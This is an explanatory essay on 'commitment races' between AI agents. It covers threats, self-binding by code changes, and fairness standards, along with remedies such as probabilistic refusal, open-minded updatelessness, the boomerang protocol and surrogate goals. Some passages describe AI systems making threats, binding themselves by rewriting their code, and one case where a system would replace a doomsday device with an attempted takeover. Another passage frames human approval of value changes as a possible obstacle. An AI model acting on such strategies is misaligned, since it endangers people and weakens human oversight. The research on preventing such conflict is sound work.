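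When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Each therefore wants to commit early. An agent that stops to think might discover the other's commitment and would submit to it. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing or ending the game by taking the larger part of a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

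"First" here refers to what each agent has learned, not to clock time. Suppose one agent commits on Monday and another, unaware of this, commits on Friday. Neither can adjust to the other, so they clash as if they had committed at the same time. Like a Stackelberg leader, the agent that is first in this sense may be the last to act in clock time.

Kokotajlo doubts that threats and destructive fights would be rare among AI systems, though they are fairly rare among people. People can't bind themselves for life on a whim, but an AI system might be able to do so by changing its code. Its commitments might also be easier to verify, its victims might find it harder to retaliate, and it might have less reason to care about its reputation.

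*Precommitments* (2026) similarly contrasts people, who can always change their minds, with software whose intentions others might be able to inspect. The essay is mostly about how binding oneself makes cooperation possible, since nobody will rely on a partner who keeps reconsidering. But it also warns against making commitments indiscriminately, and suggests that the most dangerous result may be a race to commit to severe punishments.

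### Two standards of fairness

Even agents that commit only to resisting unfair treatment can end up in conflict if they define fairness differently. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, discover the difference and end up in an all-out war.

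Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

In the ordinary $10 game, both standards give each player $5. They give different splits when one player can gain more than the other. Suppose agent A can use all $10, but agent B can use only $5. The product of their gains is still largest when each gets $5. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain, here two-thirds, so A gets $6.67 and B gets $3.33.

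If each agent demands what its own standard gives it, there are four possible results, with A's payoff first:

| | B uses Nash and asks for $5 | B uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for $3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses Nash and asks for $5** | 5, 5 | 5, 3.33 |
| **A uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and asks for $6.67** | 0, 0 | 6.67, 3.33 |

When both agents get nothing, neither is being greedy by its own standard of fairness. One of them could prevent this outcome by being willing to accept either standard, but if its opponent knew this, it would get the smaller of its two possible shares. So even agents that want only a fair deal have some reason to commit early to the definition of fairness that favors them.

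Kokotajlo argues that even a capable system might not see this coming before it commits, because the race pushes it to commit while it still understands little. He thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing such disasters, though he doesn't claim they are the default outcome.

### When two updateless agents meet

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that being updateless gives an agent an advantage over opponents that only react, but causes a problem when both agents are updateless. Each wants to understand how the other's behaviour depends on its own and choose the best policy accordingly, but it has to do this before it learns anything that might weaken its position. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

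Demski compares the two agents to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Other agents also have to choose without seeing each other's choices, but they can guess what the other side will do from past experience, which an updateless agent has set aside.

Choosing a policy also takes more thought than choosing a single action, because a policy has to cover every situation the agent might face. Yet the agent has to choose it early, and in a simple enough way for others to foresee the choice.

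An agent following UDT 1.1 can hunt a stag with its own copy because both start with the same beliefs. Two agents from different makers may start with different beliefs and so fail to coordinate. Demski sees the same difficulty in some moral philosophers' proposal that people could agree on fair rules by imagining that they don't know what position they will hold in society. People can't check that everyone else has set aside the same knowledge, so they may reason from different starting points and choose different rules.

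Agents usually need to learn about each other to settle on the same equilibrium, either by playing repeatedly or by imagining that they do. Demski notes that repetition also makes many more outcomes stable, including some very bad ones. Learning therefore helps agents coordinate, but doesn't ensure a good outcome.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, reaches a similar conclusion. Updatelessness can save an agent from commitments that are merely thoughtless. If the agent overlooked a good compromise earlier, it can still adopt it later, because a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted it to. But two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are playing chicken without seeing each other. Each will go straight if it starts out believing that the other is likely enough to swerve.

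Those beliefs can easily lead to a crash. In the game of committing or waiting, a driver gains by committing if the other is less than 11% likely to do the same. Two drivers who each put that chance at 5% will both commit and get −10 each, even though both chose reasonably given what they believed.

### If both drivers wear blindfolds

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested that refusing to look could stop a commitment race. In a game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and can't see it happen. If both drivers are blindfolded, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

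With the payoffs used here, two blindfolded drivers would be back in ordinary chicken, averaging −0.1 instead of −0.2. In the demand game, two agents that couldn't see each other's commitments might go back to splitting the money evenly, getting $5 each instead of $1.80.

Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is a kind of commitment. A blindfolded driver will act on what they already believe and hopes the other driver will see this and adjust. If each driver expects the other to adjust, they can still crash.

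Each driver would also prefer to be the only one wearing a blindfold, as long as the other expects them to go straight. The drivers would therefore have to put on their blindfolds together, or agree in advance what each will do while blindfolded. Otherwise they will race to be the first seen in a blindfold.

### Why knowing more doesn't settle it

Another commenter argued that the race depends on knowledge rather than speed. An agent that better predicts the results of its commitments can make better ones, so the more powerful agent should usually win. Kokotajlo replied that, as in the demand game, a better-informed agent that chooses only by consequences will yield to an ignorant one that has committed to war if anyone resists its plan. Greater intelligence improves an agent's own commitments, but it also makes the agent more likely to discover another agent's commitment and yield to it.

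Adding exceptions to a commitment doesn't remove the difficulty. One commenter proposed that an agent could commit to punishing threats "unless" some list of conditions holds, and thought this would protect the agent against commitments made in ignorance. Kokotajlo answered that choosing the conditions takes a lot of thought. While thinking, the agent might realise that a certain kind of opponent will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If it then adds an exception for that kind of opponent, it has yielded to the threat.

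DiGiovanni explains why competence might solve some cooperation problems but not this one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players want the same improvement, and programs that can read each other's code can reach it by each committing to cooperate if the other does. In a bargaining problem, both players want to avoid a fight but prefer different deals, and greater skill doesn't make either prefer the other's deal.

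There may also be no single best way to bargain, because how well a method works depends on the opponent. DiGiovanni argues that even highly capable agents may therefore settle on different methods if they have dealt with different opponents, or expect to.

### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky, replying to Kokotajlo, held that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. If someone demanded $6 out of $10 and he thought $5 was fair, he would accept slightly less than five times in six. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, and committing to it sooner wouldn't help. He advised distrusting any argument in which whoever moves first gets $9, especially if that agent is the computationally weaker one.

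Such a policy removes the reward for racing if opponents foresee it and choose their demands accordingly. DiGiovanni questions whether they will. The fair-minded agent fixes its policy regardless of its opponent's to avoid being exploited. The opponent may reason the same way, expect most agents to comply with an unconditional demand, and commit to a large one.

The policy also eliminates conflict only if almost everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair. Most people would probably call $5 fair in the ordinary $10 game, but the fair split is less clear when B can use only $5. Suppose A proposes $6.67 for itself and B thinks A deserves $5. Under Yudkowsky's policy, B would accept slightly less than three times in four, so more than a quarter of these deals would fail. This outcome is far better than all-out war, but it is still a loss for two agents that were both trying to be fair.

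Kokotajlo mostly agrees with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational. His argument was about agents that choose purely by consequences, and he worries that some AI systems will choose this way. Developers might build them to do so because standard accounts of rationality recommend it. A system might also reason this way early in its development and get caught in a race before it can improve.

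In later comments, though, Kokotajlo argues that agents will tend to move away from choosing purely by consequences, because those that understand the race can see how much this exposes them to exploitation. Most agents, whether evolved or trained, will probably also start out with some defences against exploitation. The more common these defences are, the less an agent gains from an aggressive commitment, because it leads to wasteful fights and may cause others to join forces against the aggressor.

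How common the defences need to be depends on the game. In the demand game, suppose some opponents insist on $5 whatever happens and the rest yield to any commitment. If more than four-ninths of opponents insist, committing to $9 earns less on average than asking for $5. In chicken, where a clash is much worse, committing to go straight stops being worthwhile when only about 11% of opponents refuse to swerve. Defences should therefore deter aggression most easily where fights are most destructive, if potential aggressors know how common the defences are.

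Kokotajlo expects advanced AI systems to handle these situations better than people do, but still treats the problem as one of his main priorities. Wei Dai is less confident. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and isn't sure a good solution exists even in theory. He also doesn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a basic structural issue he doesn't know how to resolve. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists commitment races among difficult issues that few people had previously considered.

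*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The post argues that agents are under no real pressure to hurry. They can think for as long as they like, provided that they commit before simulating each other and don't use so much computing power that nobody can simulate them. With enough time, they should be able to choose compatible or nearly compatible demands.

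The post also proposes a punishment that grows with the size of the overlap. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose a little by asking for too much, but not everything.

In a note added the day after publication, the author expressed doubts about the main argument, conceding that an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while still deciding what to commit to. This is a serious gap because an agent can foresee a choice without running a simulation, as the human in the demand game does.

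Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. An agent that has committed to resisting threats could do better by making an exception for opponents that bound themselves before they knew about the exception. This would avoid pointless fights without encouraging anyone to commit, since the exception excludes opponents that bound themselves because of it. But if agents make this exception, those that commit early and in ignorance still gain an advantage. The author continued to think that the graduated punishment might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster, but no longer relied on the claim that agents can easily resist each other's influence by not simulating.

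DiGiovanni also expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. A fair demand is safer than an aggressive one because more opponents will accept it. But he objects to treating this outcome as nearly certain, since some AI systems may have values or beliefs that make an aggressive demand look worth the risk.

One reader asked why people shouldn't leave the problem to future AI systems, which ought to be better at decision theory. DiGiovanni answered that skill at other tasks may not carry over to commitment races, and that early systems might have to bargain before they have thought much about such races. People might also build a bad decision about commitments into those systems, which would then be bound by a choice made with even less information.

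## Ways to resist a commitment at lower cost

An agent that discovers a demand for $9 can refuse just often enough to make the demand unprofitable, rather than always yielding or always refusing. It can also revise its policy when it meets a kind of opponent it had never considered. If the other side will cooperate, the two can make commitments easier to withdraw or clashes less harmful.

### Refusing with a probability

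Yudkowsky would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demander averages slightly less than the fair $5. By the same rule, the stronger agent can yield to a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. It then averages about 56 cents, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. For any demand *d* above $5, the probability is just below 5/*d*, so moderate demands usually succeed. A demand for $7, for example, succeeds about 71% of the time.

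Yudkowsky published an early form of the idea, without the lottery, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two players are about to play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and can bind themselves to an agreement. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, but the second sincerely believes the fair split is 13 for itself and 11 for the first. If the first player accepted that split, other players would have a reason to skew their own ideas of fairness. The first player can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second player 11, because both get more than 8 but the second gets less than the 12 it would get from an even split.

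The lottery comes from Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, in which children use it to divide sweets. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applied it to threats and commitments in general. In the novel, the chance of acceptance falls a little faster than the break-even rate, so greedier demands earn less on average. In the $10 game, an agent might accept a demand for $6 with 82% probability, which would earn the demander $4.92 on average, and a demand for $9 with 50% probability, which would earn $4.50.

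In chicken, suppose the stronger driver thinks both should swerve, for a payoff of 0 each. If it finds the other driver going straight, it goes straight too with probability *q*. The other driver then averages 1 − 11*q* by going straight, which is worse than the 0 it would get by swerving if *q* is above 1/11. With *q* just above 1/11, the stronger driver averages about −1.8 against a driver who never swerves, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −10 if it never did.

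The stronger driver must also swerve whenever the other driver does. If it went straight instead, an opponent who swerved would get −1 and have less to lose by going straight. The stronger driver would then need a *q* above 2/11 to deter that opponent, and would average about −2.6 against a driver who always goes straight.

If a crash is equally bad for both drivers, making it worse hardly changes the stronger driver's average result under this policy. If a crash gave both drivers −1,000, the stronger driver would have to risk it only about once in a thousand meetings, and would still average slightly better than −2 against a committed driver. But if a crash gave the stronger driver −100 and the weaker one −10, *q* would still have to be 1/11, and the stronger driver would average −10. No probability deters an opponent that doesn't mind crashing. The agent therefore needs to know its opponent's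 payoffs. If an agent knows nothing about them, Samin advises it never to give in, which could be disastrous in chicken.

The agent doesn't need to know why its opponent made the demand, because it treats every 9 alike. Nor does it reward opponents for becoming stubborn, since a stubborn opponent gets slightly less than one who asks for 5. If a share *p* of opponents will demand 9 regardless and the rest write 5, the agent averages about 5 − 4.44*p*:

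| Share committed regardless | Always yields | Writes 5 without looking | Yields to a 9 five times in nine | Yields only to commitments fixed regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 4.11 | 4.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.50 | 2.78 | 3 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 95% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.20 |

The last policy earns the most for a given *p*, but it requires a reliable test and gives opponents a reason to become stubborn. The lottery does better than always yielding when *p* is below 90%. In chicken, the limit is 55% if all the other drivers swerve, compared with only 18% for a driver who always goes straight without looking.

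Samin would use the lottery even against a stone with "Threat" written on it. A reader asked about a boulder that happens to roll towards a car, which any sensible driver would swerve to avoid. Samin agreed that an agent should swerve for boulders that nobody sent, but not for opponents who turned themselves into boulders because they expected others to swerve. The agent therefore has to consider where a commitment came from, which the lottery had seemed to make unnecessary.

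The refusal also has to be final. Suppose the weaker agent can ask for $9 and, if refused, ask for $5. It gets $9 five times in nine and $5 otherwise, so it averages about $7.20 and the stronger agent averages about $2.80. Samin suggests turning down early offers and using the lottery only for the last one. But the stronger agent then has to know which offer is last, and people sometimes have honest reasons for returning with a better offer, such as new information about what they are buying.

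Opponents have to believe that the agent will refuse whenever the lottery result is "refuse". A single refusal doesn't reveal how likely the agent was to refuse, so the agent needs either a long public record or code that others can check.

Even then, the lottery may come too late to influence the opponent. Samin recommended the lottery in the comments on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems. DiGiovanni replied that the opponent might have committed to its threat while expecting the agent to follow some other policy. In that case, the lottery wouldn't have prevented the commitment, though it would still make a clash less likely than a flat refusal would.

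Yudkowsky's 2013 method wastes less than the lottery, which makes some deals fail when two agents disagree about what is fair. If A insists on $6 of the $10 and B thinks each should get $5, the lottery gives A just under $5 on average and B about $3.33. Under the 2013 method, each agent starts with the deal it considers fair and lists deals that are increasingly bad for both sides, and they settle on a deal that appears on both lists. A could then get just under $5 and B just under $4, with about a dollar left unclaimed. But this method requires A to lower its claim, while B can use the lottery without A's help.

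Readers of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* discussed whether each side could receive what the other considers its fair share, without the small extra loss. One objected that a player would then lose nothing by reducing the other's share, and could threaten to do so. The extra loss gives each side a reason to be generous.

### Revising a commitment after discovering a new kind of opponent

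An agent may commit before it has thought of some kinds of opponent. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of one.

In their example, Alice plays chicken against a driver who can predict her. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing her own. Alice is the weaker agent because he can predict her. But if he goes straight, she must decide whether to keep to her policy or yield, which is the same question a stronger agent faces when it discovers a commitment.

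At first, Alice assumes that every predictor best-responds, so she adopts the policy of going straight whatever she sees. She expects the predictor she faces to foresee this and swerve, but he goes straight. Alice now realises that some predictors may be "crazy", meaning they go straight whatever she does.

If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and crashes. If she best-responds to what she sees, she swerves, but ordinary predictors will then go straight against her every time. An open-minded updateless agent instead asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and which policy would have been best then. Seeing this predictor go straight doesn't raise that probability.

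Let *p* be the revised probability. With the payoffs used here, always going straight has an average payoff of 1 − 11*p*, and swerving for anyone who goes straight has a payoff of −1. Alice should therefore swerve if *p* is above 2/11, about 18%. She goes straight if she settles on 5%, although she may crash, and swerves if she settles on 30%. The threshold is 10% in the original example, which has slightly different payoffs.

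Opponents can exploit this if Alice would settle on 30%. An ordinary predictor can foresee that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. He therefore goes straight, and she gets −1 against a driver who would otherwise have swerved.

Macé and colleagues prove that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised beliefs. They describe an agent that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would allow exploitation. In this example, that agent always goes straight. If 30% of predictors are crazy, it averages −2.3, while an open-minded agent that swerves gets −1. Macé and colleagues prefer the open-minded agent, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it.

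In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that this recreates the commitment race, because agents could commit to strange strategies so that others become aware of them, revise their beliefs and yield. The reply was that Alice would have wanted to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so she does no worse than a fully informed agent.

That reply is convincing if Alice's revised probability is accurate. An opponent can make her think of crazy predictors without making them common. If she correctly estimates that 5% of predictors are crazy, she keeps going straight, and an ordinary predictor who foresees this will swerve.

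Macé and colleagues leave open how to set the probability, which is the hard part. As a deliberately unrealistic illustration, they mention a rule that weights every type of opponent equally. Under this rule, Alice would assign crazy predictors a 50% probability as soon as she thought of them, and would swerve. If their true share were 5%, she would get −1 each time instead of averaging 0.45. An agent that gives every new idea this much weight is easy to exploit, because its opponents can choose which ideas to bring to its attention.

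Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a more general reason for revising early beliefs. Suppose an agent initially gives itself a 50% chance of ending up in "Lizard World", where lizards richly reward creatures whose policy is to respond to evidence in the ordinary way. An updateless agent might then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging on Earth for the sake of rewards from lizards that don't exist, and keep refusing no matter how sure it became that it was on Earth. Agents need broad starting beliefs to learn, and these will probably include many such possibilities.

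Demski then imagines people who want an AI to act on their own starting beliefs but can't decide which of two descriptions of those beliefs is right. One of them would lead the AI to cause a catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which description is correct and act on it, not to be updateless about the question. An agent unsure which beliefs it should have started with is in a similar position, so it too has reason to revise them.

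This is a good argument against keeping poor early beliefs forever, but Demski doesn't apply it to opponents who exploit revisions. Demski considers, without fully endorsing, the rule that an agent should eventually take every fact into account. An agent that followed this rule would eventually take a persistent opponent's demand for $9 into account, and yield.

### Commitments that can still come back

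Under the proposed boomerang protocol, a commitment becomes binding only after a short, fixed period, and the agent that made it can withdraw it until then. The protocol needs a shared system, such as a public blockchain or a powerful international body, that records when each agent commits and enforces the result.

Suppose the period is one minute. Driver A registers a commitment to go straight, and driver B registers the same commitment a second later, before seeing A's. They would crash without the protocol, which gives each driver until the end of their own minute to submit a sealed final decision. Only the driver who committed later may make this decision depend on the other's. A submits "I keep my commitment", and B submits "if A keeps hers, I withdraw mine". After both deadlines, they reveal their decisions, and B swerves.

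The seal stops the drivers from starting a second race to be the first to announce that they won't withdraw. Anyone who learns a final decision early may cancel it, so a driver who reveals a decision to an opponent lets the opponent cancel it.

With the payoffs used here, the first driver gets 1 and the second gets −1, so they average 0 if each is equally likely to be first. That is better than the −0.1 they average in ordinary chicken when both choose at random, or the −0.2 when each also chooses at random whether to commit beforehand. In the demand game, the first agent to commit would get $9 and the second $1, for an average of $5 instead of $1.80. The faster agent still has an advantage under this protocol, but the slower one yields instead of clashing.

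An extra rule lets the drivers improve on a hasty result by allowing A to make her decision depend on a new commitment that B registers later. In the proposal's example, swerving would ruin B's paintwork, so B offers to stop if A also stops, declare her the braver driver, and pay her a little extra. Both end up better off than if A had gone straight and B had swerved.

The biggest practical problem is getting everyone to use the boomerang protocol. An agent may prefer to bind itself some other way if it can, especially if it expects to be first. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in an ordinary game of chicken, and had earlier raised the same concern about the protocol. A driver who is sure to commit first would rather be bound immediately, because the other driver might refuse to withdraw and hope that she loses her nerve.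 Agents are more likely to accept the protocol before they know which of them is faster.

The seal also fails if one side can simulate the other. Suppose the weaker agent commits second and will never withdraw. The stronger agent can predict this without opening the sealed decision, and its best response is to withdraw its own commitment. The weaker agent then wins despite being slower. The protocol therefore works best between agents that can't predict each other, and does little to help a stronger agent that gives in because it can predict a weaker one.

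### Replacing the clash with something milder

A **safe Pareto improvement** is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Typically, they agree to replace the outcome of a clash with a less harmful one, but keep bargaining as if the original were still at stake.

Suppose two drivers who choose at random agree to replace a crash, which gives each −10, with a scrape that gives each −2. This helps only if they don't become bolder:

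| | How often each goes straight | How often they clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash** | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| **Scrape, with the same choices as before** | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |
| **Scrape, with choices adjusted to it** | 50% | 25% | −0.5 |

If the drivers risk only a scrape instead of a real crash, and go straight as rarely as before, both gain. If they adjust to the milder collision, they reach a new equilibrium in which each goes straight half the time, and both do worse than when they risked a real crash. To gain, they therefore need to commit to going straight as rarely as before, as well as to the scrape.

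A **surrogate goal** can make a clash less harmful. An agent facing threats can build a successor that also cares about avoiding something harmless, such as being sprayed with a water pistol. If the successor responds to threats of spraying exactly as it would to threats of real harm, the other side can threaten to spray it instead. If the successor refuses to give in and the threat is carried out, it gets sprayed but nobody is hurt. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

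*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) aims to make agents built on language models respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. It notes that surrogate goals must be credible but don't harm the other player or require anyone to judge who has the stronger bargaining position. A policy of never giving in harms the other player, who then has more reason to oppose it.

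Agents can also agree in advance on what to do if talks fail. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. A demands 50% of the influence, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each could instead submit a program that makes the same demand but, if both programs allow it, replaces the doomsday device with an attempted takeover. Their demands are still incompatible, and one of them may still lose badly, but they avoid the worst outcome. In another version, they abide by the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

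A change that would benefit everyone can still fail because an agent doesn't want to take part. The agenda describes several reasons an agent might refuse. An opponent that takes part might demand more because a clash is now less harmful. An opponent that stays out might bargain harder against agents known to take part. And the agents might insist on different replacements, creating a new bargaining problem.

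DiGiovanni illustrated the first worry in a 2023 discussion of Yudkowsky's method of stepping down from a fair deal. An AI system called Clippy expects its opponent to back down if there is no procedure for avoiding a fight. If Clippy agrees to such a procedure, the opponent may feel safe enough to demand more, so Clippy refuses. To persuade Clippy, the opponent has to show that its demand would be the same whether or not Clippy took part, a condition the 2026 agenda calls participation independence.

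A stricter condition is that the agent would have made the same demand if it had known from the start that its opponent would stay out. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but have chosen that figure only because it expected the opponent to take part. If it would have demanded 50% had it known the opponent would stay out, it meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

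DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, found conditions under which each agent prefers to use the same safe Pareto improvement. That improvement leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. In chicken, two drivers who both went straight would get at least −1 each instead of −10.

These results assume that the agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. They also assume that an agent doesn't expect others to bargain harder when doing so would make those others lose the milder outcome. According to the agenda, one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the milder outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

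DiGiovanni thinks capable AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but might lose the chance through an early mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It also plans to study when agents would want to use them, and to prepare AI systems to help with the research.

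### Against an opponent that never adjusts

Probabilistic refusal and open-minded updatelessness are available to an agent acting alone, though neither can deter an opponent that doesn't know about the policy. The other two proposals require the opponent to join a shared system or agree to a milder clash. In chicken, an agent using each of them would get the following against a driver who always goes straight:

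| | Agent's payoff | What the other side has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing with a probability** | About −1.8 on average | Nothing, but it must know the odds for the policy to deter it |
| **Open-minded updatelessness** | −1 if the agent thinks more than 18% of drivers are like this, otherwise −10 | Nothing, but it must know the policy for it to deter |
| **Boomerang protocol** | −1 if the agent withdraws, otherwise −10 | Register its commitments in the same system |
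| **Safe Pareto improvement** | −1 if the agent yields, and the milder payoff if it refuses | Accept the milder clash without becoming bolder |

None of these methods gets the agent more than the −1 it would get by swerving. They help only when opponents change their behaviour or when a clash would have happened anyway.

An opponent with a fixed demand can still take part in a safe Pareto improvement if its maker planned for this. For example, a program could always go straight but agree to a scrape instead of a crash with any driver who agrees to the same. Adding this instruction doesn't leave the maker worse off if other drivers yield as often as before. A program whose only instruction is to go straight can't make this agreement.

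Two of the proposals can be combined. Suppose an opponent has agreed to replace a crash with a scrape that gives each driver −2. A scrape deters the opponent less, so the stronger driver has to go straight more than a third of the time, instead of one time in eleven, to make the opponent's commitment unprofitable. But because a scrape also does much less damage, the stronger driver averages about −1.3 against a driver who never swerves, instead of −1.8.
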